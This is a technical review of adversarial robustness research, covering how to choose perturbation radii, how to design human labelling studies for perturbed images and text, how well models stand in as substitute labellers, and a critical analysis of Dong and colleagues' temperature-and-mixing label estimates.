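Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, gave every training image its own radius. They reported better accuracy on unmodified images with a marginal loss of robustness. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) describes the update rule. After each pass through the data, an image's radius grows by a fixed amount if the attack on it failed and shrinks by a fixed amount if the attack succeeded. A related method, max-margin training, enlarges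 the distance between each correctly classified input and the model's decision boundary.

These radii depend on the model's boundary, not the oracle's. If the model misclassifies a clear picture of a horse because of faint noise, the attack succeeds and the radius shrinks, even though the true class hasn't changed. The attack fails if the model still outputs "horse" after the picture has become a deer, and the radius then grows further. The update can therefore be wrong in either direction. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) offers a more modest explanation of the benefit, which is that smaller radii keep the model from fitting hard pairs of input and label. This can improve training without making any label more accurate.

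Chowdhury and Urner's rule uses half the distance to the nearest example of another class, so it does not depend on the model. But that distance is only an upper limit on ε*, and halving it is a guess about where the class changes.

### Restricting the direction of the perturbation

If some directions cannot affect the class, an attacker can move an input far along them without making its label uncertain. Vilucchio and colleagues calculate exactly how restricting attacks to such directions affects linear classifiers. The true class depends on a weighted sum of the features, and their consistent attacks must leave that sum unchanged. For normally distributed inputs, noiseless labels and an ℓ2 limit, this restriction is equivalent to multiplying the radius by the sine of the angle between the model's weights and the true ones. If the angle is 30 degrees, consistent attacks of radius 1 cause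 as many errors as unrestricted attacks of radius 0.5. If the weights are perfectly aligned, consistent attacks cause no errors at any radius.

Vilucchio and colleagues also point out that consistent attacks are only some of the perturbations that preserve the label. The errors these attacks cause are therefore a lower bound on the errors from all label-preserving perturbations, and the usual robust error is an upper bound. But computing the lower bound requires the true weights, and photographs have no known equivalent. That leaves transformations people already trust to preserve the label. Raghunathan and colleagues list small rotations, horizontal flips, changes in brightness or contrast, and synonyms in text. They also list small norm-limited perturbations, but whether those preserve the label is what needs checking.

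Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the dangerous directions from data instead. For each image x, they take up to 50 representative training images from every other class. Each such image x̃ defines an unsafe direction u, which points from x to x̃. Their measure, called projected displacement, is

$$d_{PD}(x, \delta) = \max_{u} \; \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}$$

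The inner product ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far the perturbation moves the input towards x̃. A perturbation reaches the limit of 1 when it moves the input halfway towards some image of another class. Large noise can stay within the limit because it does not point towards any particular image.

They tested the measure on ImageNet with 30 kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. They compared these with perturbations that replaced an image entirely with one from another class. No ℓ∞ threshold could exclude the replacements without also excluding many harmless changes, whereas projected displacement separated the two groups fairly well. They then removed the unsafe part of AutoAttack's perturbations at 16/255 and rescored RobustBench models. The best model's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another model's rose from 4% to 17%, bringing it closer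 to models that had ranked well above it.

However, a complete replacement is the easiest class change to detect, and an attacker looks for much smaller ones. On the number line, projected displacement allows the same movement towards the other class as Chowdhury and Urner's rule, so it too can permit inputs beyond the boundary. The higher scores may also be partly due to a weaker attack, because Muthukumar and colleagues altered the perturbations after the search instead of searching within the new limit. They note that attacks adapted to the limit often give lower scores.

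### Using a perceptual distance

Perceptual distances compare two images by their representations inside a neural network. DreamSim, for instance, was trained on human judgements of similarity. In the experiment with ordinary damage, Muthukumar and colleagues found that it too could separate harmless changes from replacements. Its main weakness is that attackers can fool any distance that relies on a neural network, so an attacker can look for a perturbation that changes the class while the measured distance stays small.

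Addepalli and colleagues use an older measure, LPIPS, to steer the attack towards label-preserving perturbations. Their attack maximises

$$L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x')$$

The second term penalises visible change, and they set λ to the smallest value at which most of the perturbed images keep their class. LPIPS could distinguish class-changing images from the others when it used an adversarially trained network, but not when it used the standard one. When they removed the penalty from their full training method, accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images fell from 80.2% to 78.5%. The penalty appears to help, but it makes class changes less common rather than ruling them out.

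### A procedure for choosing a radius

A published radius is a poor substitute for checking whether a perturbation can change the class. Addepalli and colleagues treat perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible, and so assume that they preserve the label, and report that images perturbed at 32/255 often change class. But Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers rejected 727 of the images that their model misclassified at 8/255. The two groups attacked different models, and attacks on better-trained models tend to produce perturbations that look more like another class.

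1. Fix the oracle and the norm, and write down which harmless changes the model must withstand. If these include strong blur or heavy noise, test them separately, because a norm large enough to include them will probably include class changes too.
2. For each input, compute the distance to the nearest example with a different label. Inspect the closest pairs for duplicates and labelling mistakes. Any radius that reaches half of a remaining distance is too large for at least one of the two inputs, or makes the image between them unreadable.
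3. Search for class changes below that ceiling. Attack the most robust model available, aiming at similar classes such as cat and dog, and include low-contrast images. Random noise and attacks on ordinary networks are likely to miss the dangerous perturbations.
4. Make each perturbation at a large radius and then reduce it to several smaller ones, as Addepalli and colleagues did for their comparisons. Ask people to label the results, and record separately how many images changed class and how many became unreadable. If none of 300 randomly chosen images changed class, the true share under that search could still be about 1%, and a better search could find more.
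5. Choose the largest radius at which the share of changed or unreadable images is small compared with the differences you want to measure. If two models differ by two percentage points, a 3% share of wrong labels could reverse their order.
6. If the application requires a larger radius than this, keep the larger radius but obtain new labels for the perturbed inputs, or restrict the attack to transformations that people have checked.
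7. Repeat the main analysis at a second radius. Mouton and colleagues did so for their medical images at 4/255 and 8/255. The larger radius slightly lowered the robust models' accuracy, but the overall pattern was the same.

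## Collecting human labels for perturbed inputs

When the oracle is a panel of people, researchers find the true label of a perturbed input by asking the panel what the input shows. The panelists' answers depend on how long they look, which options they have and exactly what they are asked. A badly designed study can therefore report class changes that did not happen or miss real ones.

### What labellers see and for how long

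Labellers should see the perturbed image without the original, because someone who has just labelled a clear photograph of a horse will probably recognise the horse in a perturbed copy. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, gave clean and perturbed images to separate groups of people. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes an arrangement that needs fewer people, in which everyone labels a mixture of clean and perturbed images but nobody sees the same photograph at two levels of perturbation.

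A panel that stands in for a careful observer needs no time limit. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed that perturbations can mislead people who see an image only briefly. They showed 38 people photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They had used ten networks to perturb each photograph toward the wrong class, with changes of up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer fitted the picture.

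In the time-limited cat-and-dog task, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the attacked photographs than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on them than on the control photographs. People without a time limit generally still gave the original class. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the true class had not changed and that the hurried viewers had made mistakes. They are treating unhurried viewers as the oracle. A study of how drivers read road signs at a glance could reasonably use hurried viewers instead.

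Removing the time limit may not remove the effect completely. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) repeated the cat-and-dog task with unlimited time in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. People got 13.5% of the attacked photographs wrong, against 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that perturbations of this size may simply hide parts of the picture that people need.

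### The question and the permitted answers

The safest question is "What does this image show?", with every class in the dataset and "cannot tell" as options. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) split this into two steps in an early MNIST study, asking 349 people whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. In both formats, one answer corresponds to the oracle's garbage class.

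Without a "cannot tell" option, people who see nothing in an image have to guess, and their guesses count as votes. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo gave their labellers nine animal categories and no such option. In one test they started from pure random noise and perturbed it toward a chosen category. People picked that category 70% of the time, more often than when the starting point was a photograph, although for some categories the resulting images were often unconvincing. A greenish texture may be enough to make people choose "frog" when none of the nine categories fits well.

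*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found the same weakness in studies that compare people's labels with networks' labels. Some of the agreement came from participants choosing from a short list of answers and making educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. With better controls, agreement dropped to near chance.

Changing the question can also change the label people give. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) asked people to identify the label that a machine had given to each image. For photographs with a small altered patch, 87% of people identified the machine's label more often than chance. The patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the target class, so people can identify the machine's label without agreeing with it.

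Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, asked five people whether the network's label was relevant to the image, and counted the label as correct if at least four said yes. For ImageNet photographs that the researchers had attacked with ten small steps, the paper reports that people accepted 22.01% of the network's labels. Its results table implies a lower figure, about 17% of the errors, because counting accepted labels as correct reduced the error rate from 92.04% to 76.78%.

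Neither figure measures how often the attack changed an image's class. ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, and a picture labelled "airliner" also shows a wing. In one of the published examples, the attacked network labelled a jeep with a red cross on it "ambulance". The cross was there before the attack, so there was presumably already a case for that label. People also accepted many of the network's mistakes on unmodified photographs, enough to lower its error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%. Detecting a change would have required asking people about the same label on the clean version of each photograph.

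Stock and Cisse also tried showing labellers only the parts of each attacked image that mattered most to the network's decision. Agreement with the network rose to 30.80%. Labellers should see the whole input, because a crop chosen using the model biases them toward the model's answer.

### Clean images, noise and inattentive labellers

People also mislabel clean images, so a study has to measure how often they do. The five people in the pilot study for *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* labeled 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a 15% error rate on perturbed images would not have been evidence that the perturbations caused errors. The clean images should be of the same kind as the perturbed ones and randomly mixed in with them.

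A second control adds random noise of the same size to the same image. It helps explain a result by distinguishing a perturbation that carries the features of another class from one that merely hides the object. The control is not needed to establish the label, because if everyone calls the perturbed image of a horse a deer, the label has changed regardless of how they would label the noisy image.

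Online studies also need a way to detect participants who aren't paying attention. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) sets out a protocol for testing whether people notice a change. It begins with a colour blindness test and a check that participants understand the task, and it includes attention checks in the main part. Veerabadran and colleagues placed 8 obvious questions among 104, and in most of their experiments they ended the session if a participant got one of the 8 wrong.

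Attention checks should not use the images under study. If the organisers discard everyone who does badly on clean CIFAR-10 thumbnails, they may lose attentive people with ordinary eyesight and end up with a panel that performs better than the population it represents. Gaziv and colleagues avoided this by mixing in plain blue circles and triangles. They used the errors on these shapes to estimate how often each person answered at random, then corrected the other results for it. If someone guesses at random among nine options on 10% of the trials, a true rate of 60% appears as 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 11%, or about 55%.

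### How many votes an image needs

Suppose that 70% of all suitable labellers would call an image a 5. The share in a panel of n people varies around that figure with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

If 70% of people would choose a given label, its share of 40 votes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the panel's share will usually lie between 56% and 84%. With 5 votes the standard error is 20 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take more than 230 votes.

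A threshold turns this uncertainty into wrong labels. Suppose a study counts a label as changed when at least 70% of 40 people agree on a new class. An image for which exactly 70% of all people would choose that class meets the threshold only slightly more than half the time, and one for which 60% would choose it still meets the threshold about 13% of the time. For images near the threshold, the vote counts are more informative than the resulting label.

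How to allocate a limited number of judgements depends on the purpose of the study. Researchers who want to know how often an attack changes the class should label more images. With 100 images and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is at least 5 percentage points even if the panel labels every image perfectly. If they need a label distribution for each image, they should collect more votes per image.

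It is best to apply the threshold twice. An image has changed class if at least 70% of labelers agree on a new class, and it has kept its class if at least 70% agree on the original. All other images are unclear, including those that most labelers mark "cannot tell".

### The MNIST study

Tramèr and colleagues ran the best-known study of perturbations that change the true label. For each of 100 test digits, they slightly rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits, then used an automated search to find one close to the original. A sparse attack copied from that image into the original only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit. A second attack moved every pixel toward that image, by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One member of the team also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limits.

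Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them clean and half perturbed. The table shows how many labels changed by the 70% threshold.

| Perturbation | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Sparse, automated | 55% |
| Radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| Radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| Radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful sparse attacks changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. All labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 clean digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two, so carelessness cannot explain the results for the perturbed digits.

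At a radius of 0.4, the algorithm changed the label of 37% of images, and a person with an image editor did so more than twice as often. The rate from an automated search is therefore only a lower bound on the share of images whose label a permitted perturbation can change.

The labels of individual images are less certain than a panel of 40 suggests. Each person judged 50 perturbed digits, giving 2,000 judgements across at least 350 different images, or fewer than six votes per image on average. With six votes, the standard error at a true share of 70% is 19 points, and passing the threshold takes five votes. This makes borderline cases unreliable but can hardly explain a difference as large as that between 37% and 88%. The breakdown for the sparse attack also contains a mistake, since its 55 changed images, 34 that kept their label and 18 without a consensus add up to 107 out of 100.

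Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often six classifiers gave the new label on the images whose label had changed:

| Classifier | Clean digits | Sparse | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defence against sparse changes | 99% | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 99% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 99% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
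| Adversarial training, ℓ2 radius 2 | 99% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

ABS and Binary-ABS are defences that model what each digit looks like. The undefended network agreed with people most often in every column. A certified model also kept the old label on most of the hand-made images. The middle columns are based on few images. Only 21 labels changed at radius 0.3, so each image there changes the result by almost 5 percentage points.

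Agreement was mostly lower at radius 0.3 than at 0.4 because each column includes only images that people relabelled, and smaller changes to these images are less likely to alter a model's output.

All six classifiers in the table match people's labels on 99% of clean digits, but the best of them missed two thirds of the label changes at radius 0.3. Accuracy on clean images is therefore a very poor basis for choosing a model to relabel perturbed ones.

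### Changed, unclear and slightly shifted photographs

Digit labels are relatively easy to change, since a few strokes separate a 3 from a 5. Sharif and colleagues studied digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with 399 people in total. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw clean images. A second saw images with changes that fooled a network but were meant to be hard for people to notice, and a third saw images with changes of about the same size that were meant to mislead people as well.

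| Limit on the change | Clean | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Photographs, ℓ2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Photographs, ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the shares of answers that matched the original label. The perturbations in each row were nearly the same size, so most of the difference between the last two columns comes from their direction. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* gives another example. In its tests, people still labelled 90% of digits correctly when an automated attack had altered up to about 14% of the pixels, three times as many pixels as in Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits.

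The confidence ratings distinguish images that changed class from images that became unclear. The hand-edited digits had changed class, because a majority vote gave the original label for none of them and people were nearly as confident as those who saw clean digits (4.19 against 4.47). Most of the misleading photographs had probably become unclear, since average confidence fell to about 3, from 4.31 and 4.45 on the clean ones. The accuracy figures alone could not have shown this difference, because Sharif and colleagues offered no "cannot tell" option.

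Photographs can change class too, at least with larger perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues tried to create a particular new category, besides erasing the original one, again within an ℓ2 distance of 30. People who saw the perturbed photographs for 200 milliseconds chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the intended category, within the same limit, had no such effect.

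An ℓ2 distance of 30 is large compared with those in most robustness tests, but small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs. For images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, it amounts to an average change of about 20 brightness steps per value. At this image size, a perturbation with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has an ℓ2 distance of at most 12. The brief display is less of a concern than in Elsayed and colleagues' study, because the size of the disruption hardly varied for display times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

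The 60% is an average over many images, some of which had only two labellers. It is good evidence that such perturbations often produce a new class, but it doesn't show which photographs changed class. Relabelling the images would require more labellers per image and a way for people to say that they see no animal.

Much smaller perturbations can influence people's choices without changing any label. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of nearly identical photographs with no time limit. For example, participants saw two versions of the same omelette photograph, one perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward a different class, and chose which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 brightness steps, people's choices followed the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network not used to create the perturbations. The effect on people was small but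 statistically reliable, with almost 400 participants, and it grew with the radius.

The comparison only shows which of two pictures has slightly more of some quality that people associate with cats, so the 52% is not the probability that the omelette is a cat. Almost anyone asked to name either picture would call it an omelette, so the inherited label is still correct here. When people labelled single images, they made few errors even at a radius of 16.

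To distinguish a slight shift in perception from a change of class, a study has to show people one image at a time and let them choose from the full list of classes. If fewer people choose the original class, the perturbation had some effect, but only agreement on a particular new class shows that the label has changed. Paired comparisons detect much smaller shifts, so they are useful for studying perception but misleading as a source of labels.

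### Text

Text has no equivalent of a pixel change too faint to see, because readers can see every altered word. A single word can also reverse the meaning, as when inserting "not" into "the film was good" turns a positive review into a negative one. Limiting the number of changed words therefore gives even less assurance that the true label stays the same than limiting pixel changes does.

Many attacks on text replace words with supposed synonyms. They often find these by comparing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words occur. Antonyms often occur in similar contexts, since people write about both cheap and expensive phones, so the word with the closest embedding may be an antonym.

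In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that two leading attacks of this kind often failed to preserve the original text's meaning, and that 38% of the perturbations introduced grammatical errors. The researchers then used human judgements to set stricter limits on how much the altered words and sentences could differ from the originals. These limits better preserved meaning and grammar, but they reduced the attacks' success rate by more than 70 percentage points. Most of the apparent successes therefore depended on substitutions that readers would not accept as paraphrases.

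Fewer than 70% of the labels may be wrong, since a review can lose some of its meaning, or its grammar, and remain clearly positive. A labelling study for text should ask two groups of readers separate questions. One group sees only the altered text and performs the task itself, for example by deciding whether a review is positive. The other compares the altered text with the original and judges whether the meaning is the same. The first group's answers give the label, and the second group's show whether the attack met its own requirement to preserve meaning.

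Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used people to filter attacks on a larger scale when they built *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark based on a well-known set of language-understanding tasks. They applied 14 attack methods and found that around 90% of the generated examples were invalid or ambiguous, because the attack had changed the meaning or the text also misled human annotators. They removed these examples, so the inherited labels are far more reliable in the finished benchmark than in the raw output of the attacks.

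Neither a filtered benchmark nor Suggala and colleagues' definition of adversarial risk can detect a model that ignores real changes, such as an inserted "not". Testing for that requires texts whose label people agree has changed. Tramèr and colleagues point to work by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to make minimal edits that change what a document means. The edited documents are the counterpart of the hand-edited digits, and whoever edited a document knows its intended new label.

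### Models as substitute labellers

Human votes are expensive, and a model that can process images or text could supply labels instead. Bartoldson and colleagues already counted GPT-4 as one of four labellers for their CIFAR-10 images. But a substitute has to agree with people on perturbed inputs, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* compares people with two such substitutes: a second CIFAR-10 network not used in the attack, and CLIP, a general model trained to match images with captions. The table shows how often each labeller still chose the original class after large perturbations that left the attacked network's prediction unchanged. These perturbations had ℓ2 sizes of about 8 and 16, and the random noise matched the smaller size.

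| Images | People | Second network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, size 8 | 37% | 64% | 66% |
| Random noise, size 8 | 44% | 15% | 17% |
| Attacked, size 16 | 8% | 48.5% | 24% |

Both models recognised far more of the attacked images than people did, and far fewer of the noisy ones. People found the two kinds about equally hard, as far as the small number of answers can show. A single correction for a model's general skill at reading damaged images would therefore not work, because the error changes direction with the kind of damage. CLIP's pattern also reversed on ImageNet photographs, where it named 33% of the attacked images and 61% of the noisy ones correctly at the largest perturbation.

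Part of the gap at size 16 comes from the answer options. The models always had to name a class, but people could choose "cannot tell" and did so in 10 of 12 judgements (83%). Of the other two answers, one was right and one was wrong. If people had guessed at random among ten classes in those 10 cases, about one more answer would have been right, raising the human score to roughly 17%. That is close to CLIP's 24% but well below the second network's 48.5%. With only five people in the pilot, the exact size of any of these gaps is uncertain.

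CLIP is an old model, and current multimodal models may agree more closely with people. Their results on clean images cannot establish that, as the MNIST classifiers showed, and neither can a high overall rate of agreement. If 90% of the perturbed images have kept their class, a program that copies the inherited label agrees with the panel 90% of the time and finds none of the changes.

A fair test of a model as a substitute for human labellers uses perturbed images that people have already labelled, including some made with the attack that the practitioner plans to use. It gives the substitute a "cannot tell" option and reports agreement separately for images whose labels are unchanged, changed or unclear. The substitute should also have as little as possible in common with the classifier under test, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes. This is especially difficult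 for text, where both may be versions of the same language model.

A model that fails this test as a replacement for a panel can still make the panel's work more efficient. Suppose the model flags 5% of 10,000 perturbed images as having changed class, and people then label a random 500 of them. If people find changes in 6% of that sample and the model flags 4% of it, the model underestimates the rate by 2 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the whole set is 7%. This corrects the estimated rate but not the individual labels. To correct those, people still have to look at the images, starting with the ones where the model disagrees with the inherited label or abstains.

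## Estimating the label distribution with a trained model

Adversarial training perturbs far too many images for a panel to label. Dong and colleagues made 160 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images and perturbed every image afresh in each pass, producing roughly 8 million perturbed images. For labels, they used adjusted probabilities from a second classifier that had already been adversarially trained.

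### From class scores to a label

The method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier adversarially in the usual way, with inherited labels.
2. Apply it to the perturbed input x'. It computes a score z_j for each class j.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with a temperature T. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme.
4. Mix the result with the inherited label y, giving the model a weight of λ and the inherited label a weight of 1 − λ.
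5. Choose T and λ by their performance on validation data, which are images held back from training.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$p_T(j \mid x') = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}} \qquad\qquad \hat{p}(j \mid x') = \lambda\, p_T(j \mid x') + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

Performance in step 5 means the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p̂ over the validation labels. An estimate that gives the validation label a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. The best settings on CIFAR-10 were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.80. They were similar for CIFAR-100 (1.53 and 0.83) and Tiny ImageNet (1.23 and 0.85).

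Suppose there are three classes, the inherited label is "horse", and the model's scores are 2 for horse, 1 for deer and 0 for dog. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the label develops as follows:

| Step | Horse | Deer | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities (T = 1) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| After softening (T = 1.47) | 56.7% | 28.7% | 14.6% |
| After mixing (λ = 0.80) | 65.4% | 23.0% | 11.6% |

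If the attack had instead swapped the scores of horse and deer, the final label would be 45.4% deer and 43.0% horse. The new class gets the higher final probability only when its softened probability exceeds that of the inherited class by more than (1 − λ)/λ, which is 25 percentage points here. With λ = 0.5, the difference would have to exceed 100 points, so the estimate could never show a change of class. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues, which Dong and colleagues used for comparison, fixed λ at 0.5 and T at 2.

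### Why the model's probabilities might be close to the truth

The case for starting from this model is a lemma which states that, after enough adversarial training, its probabilities approximate the true label distribution. The lemma needs four assumptions:

- The clean labels contain no errors. An ambiguous image may have either of two labels by chance, but nobody may have recorded the wrong one. The average label of many similar images can then stand in for their true distribution.
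- The true distribution changes slowly with the input. If the input moves a distance d, the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities add up to at most L·d. Without this, a neighbour's label would say nothing about x.
- Many training inputs lie close together. The proof covers the training inputs with M balls of radius r, where r is at least ε, and averages the labels in each ball. The more inputs a ball contains, the smaller the sampling error.
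- The model minimises its training loss, and its own predictions also change slowly, with a constant L_θ in place of L. A smooth model cannot fit every label in a ball separately, so it does best by predicting roughly their average.

The proof applies the first assumption to the attacked inputs, even though their inherited labels may be wrong. The resulting error is limited because x' is within ε of x, and the second assumption bounds how much their label distributions can differ. Accounting for this difference would add a term to the bound.

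The fourth assumption conflicts with the known tendency of large networks to memorise their training labels. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be inaccurate if the classifier is not carefully regularised to keep it from fitting those labels too closely.

### What the bound guarantees on CIFAR-10

For N training inputs and K classes, the lemma states that with probability at least 1 − δ

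$$TV\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x),\, p(\cdot|x)\big) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\kappa M K}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} \;+\; \Big(\big(\tfrac{3}{2}-\tfrac{1}{K}\big)L_\theta + L\Big)\, r$$

The first term is the sampling error in the average labels. The second allows for changes in the true distribution and in the model's predictions across a ball. The constant κ ≥ 1 sets how many inputs the result covers. A fraction of at least 1 − 1/κ of the training inputs lie in balls that contain at least N/(κM) inputs, and the bound applies to these inputs and their surroundings.

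CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes. Take κ = 2, so that the bound covers at least half of the images, and δ = 0.05. If 1,000 balls cover the dataset, each ball that counts contains at least 25 images, and the first term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1{,}000 \times 10}{2 \times 50{,}000} \times \ln 40} \approx 0.86$$

Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so this bound guarantees almost nothing. If the true distribution and the model's predictions each change by at most 0.1 over the radius of a ball, the second term adds 0.24 and brings the total above 1. Extending the bound to 90% of the images, with κ = 10, raises the first term alone to 1.9. With κ = 2, the first term would fall to 0.1 only if 13 or fewer balls covered the whole dataset, which is hardly more than one per class.

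A thousand balls is probably far too few. At the usual radius of 8/255, or 0.031, two images in the same ball differ by at most 0.062 in any pixel. CIFAR-10 images probably differ by much more than that, even within a class, so most balls would contain a single image. With one ball per image, the first term is about 6.

The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes imply that a ball on CIFAR-10 needs a radius of at least 0.106, more than three times the usual ε, to contain two differently labelled training images. In any smaller ball, the average label is 100% for one class. A model that matched these averages exactly would be certain about every training image, so there would be no label distribution to extract. When an adversarially trained network gives an image probabilities of 67% for horse and 24% for deer, those figures must come from something other than conflicting labels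 within ε, such as the network's limited capacity or its treatment of features that horses and deer share over longer distances.

The bound is a worst case, and the real error may be much smaller. But even with unlimited data, the lemma would not give the model a smaller error bound than the inherited distribution has. By the second assumption, the distribution at x is within Lε/2 of the distribution at x' in total variation, while the lemma's bound for the model is never below Lr, which is at least Lε. In practice the inherited label is a single class, not the distribution at x. The model's probabilities may therefore still improve on it for ambiguous images, but only experiments can show whether they do.

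### What the temperature and mixing theorems prove

Dong and colleagues offer a theorem in support of each adjustment. The temperature theorem concerns a perturbed input that the model classifies correctly, meaning that the model's top class is also the most probable under the true distribution. As printed, it states that some T brings the model's probabilities at least as close to the true distribution as they were before. Setting T = 1 leaves them unchanged, so the statement is true of any model and any input. The version published at NeurIPS in 2022 has the same wording.

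The proof shows, more usefully, that for every correctly classified input, some temperature makes the model's estimate at least as close to the true distribution as a label that names one class with certainty. It sets T so that the model's probability for the top class equals the true one, and it compares the result with the inherited label instead of with the unadjusted model. If the true distribution in the earlier example is 60% horse, 30% deer and 10% dog, a temperature of about 1.28 gives the horse 60%. The total variation distance from the truth is then 0.03, against 0.40 for the label "horse".

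This temperature does not necessarily improve on T = 1. Suppose the true probabilities of five classes are 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the model outputs 36%, 34%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The distance is 0.14. Lowering the temperature until the first class reaches 50% also raises the second to 43% and reduces the others to about 2% each, which increases the distance to 0.23.

The mixing theorem has the same weakness, because λ = 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. The theorem covers inputs that the model misclassifies and whose most probable class has a true probability of at least one half. The proof sets λ so that the inherited class gets its true probability, and relies on the assumption that this class is still the most probable one. Under that assumption, adding weight to the inherited label moves the estimate in the right direction.

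If the perturbation has really changed the class, mixing in the inherited label makes the estimate worse. Suppose the true distribution at x' is 80% deer and 20% horse, and the softened model gives deer 56.7%, horse 28.7% and dog 14.6%. The distance between them is 0.23, and mixing in 20% of the inherited label "horse" raises it to 0.35. The theorem therefore supports mixing only where the inherited label gives the right class but is too confident.

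Both theorems also assume that the setting is chosen separately for each input, using the true distribution that the method is supposed to find. In practice, the same T and λ must be used for every image, and they are chosen using validation data.

### Whose label the fit targets

Minimizing the negative log-likelihood is a sound way to fit probabilities because, on average, the loss is lowest when the estimate matches the distribution that produced the validation labels. The meaning of the fitted estimate therefore depends on where those labels came from. In the main text of their paper, Dong and colleagues write the validation pairs as (x', y') and argue that the fit brings the estimate closer to the true distribution at x'. Their argument would be right if someone had labelled the perturbed validation images.

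According to their appendix on the method, they build the validation set by attacking clean validation images with ten steps of projected gradient descent at a radius of 8/255. They don't mention relabelling the attacked images, so the labels y' appear to be those of the original images.

The treatment of validation images in step 4 also supports this reading. The step requires the inherited label, which for a validation image would be its clean label. But Dong and colleagues write that the label to be mixed in is defined only for training images. For validation images they replace it with the prediction of a surrogate, a model trained for so long that it has overfitted the inherited training labels. The surrogate makes sense if the clean labels are already serving as the answers, because mixing them into the estimate as well would give a perfect score at λ = 0 and make the fit pointless.

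In the earlier number line example, the attacker moves every input at 0.5 to −0.5, where the natural probability of class 1 is 0.27, and half of all the inherited labels are 1. On these labels, an estimate of 0.50 has a negative log-likelihood of 0.69, which is better than the 0.81 for the natural probability of 0.27. The fit therefore moves toward 0.50, the attack-aware probability that the original's label was 1. Adversarial training in the first step moves the model's estimates in the same direction, because it also rewards correct guesses about the original.

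This is the right target for estimating the original's label, but it is wrong for estimating the label of x' itself wherever the perturbation has changed the class. That error will not show up in the validation score.

The surrogate also makes λ hard to interpret. During fitting, λ divides the weight between the model's prediction and the surrogate's, which is softened and sometimes wrong. The same λ is then used in training to weight the model's prediction against the inherited label, which puts all its probability on one class. A value of 0.80 partly reflects how poor the surrogate was, so it does not mean that inherited labels should get a weight of 20%.

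### Tests in which the true distribution is known

To test whether one T and one λ could suit every image, Dong and colleagues built a dataset with known probabilities. They blended each CIFAR-10 training image with a random image of a different class, in proportions ρ and 1 − ρ, and took those proportions as the true label distribution, so a blend of 70% horse and 30% truck would have a 70% probability of horse. They then labelled every blend with only the first image's class, to imitate an inherited label that has become too certain.

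For each correctly classified blend, they calculated the best temperature without mixing, and most values fell between 0.5 and 1.5. For each misclassified blend, they calculated the best λ at a temperature of 1, and most values fell between 0.5 and 0.7. They conclude that a common setting is reasonable.

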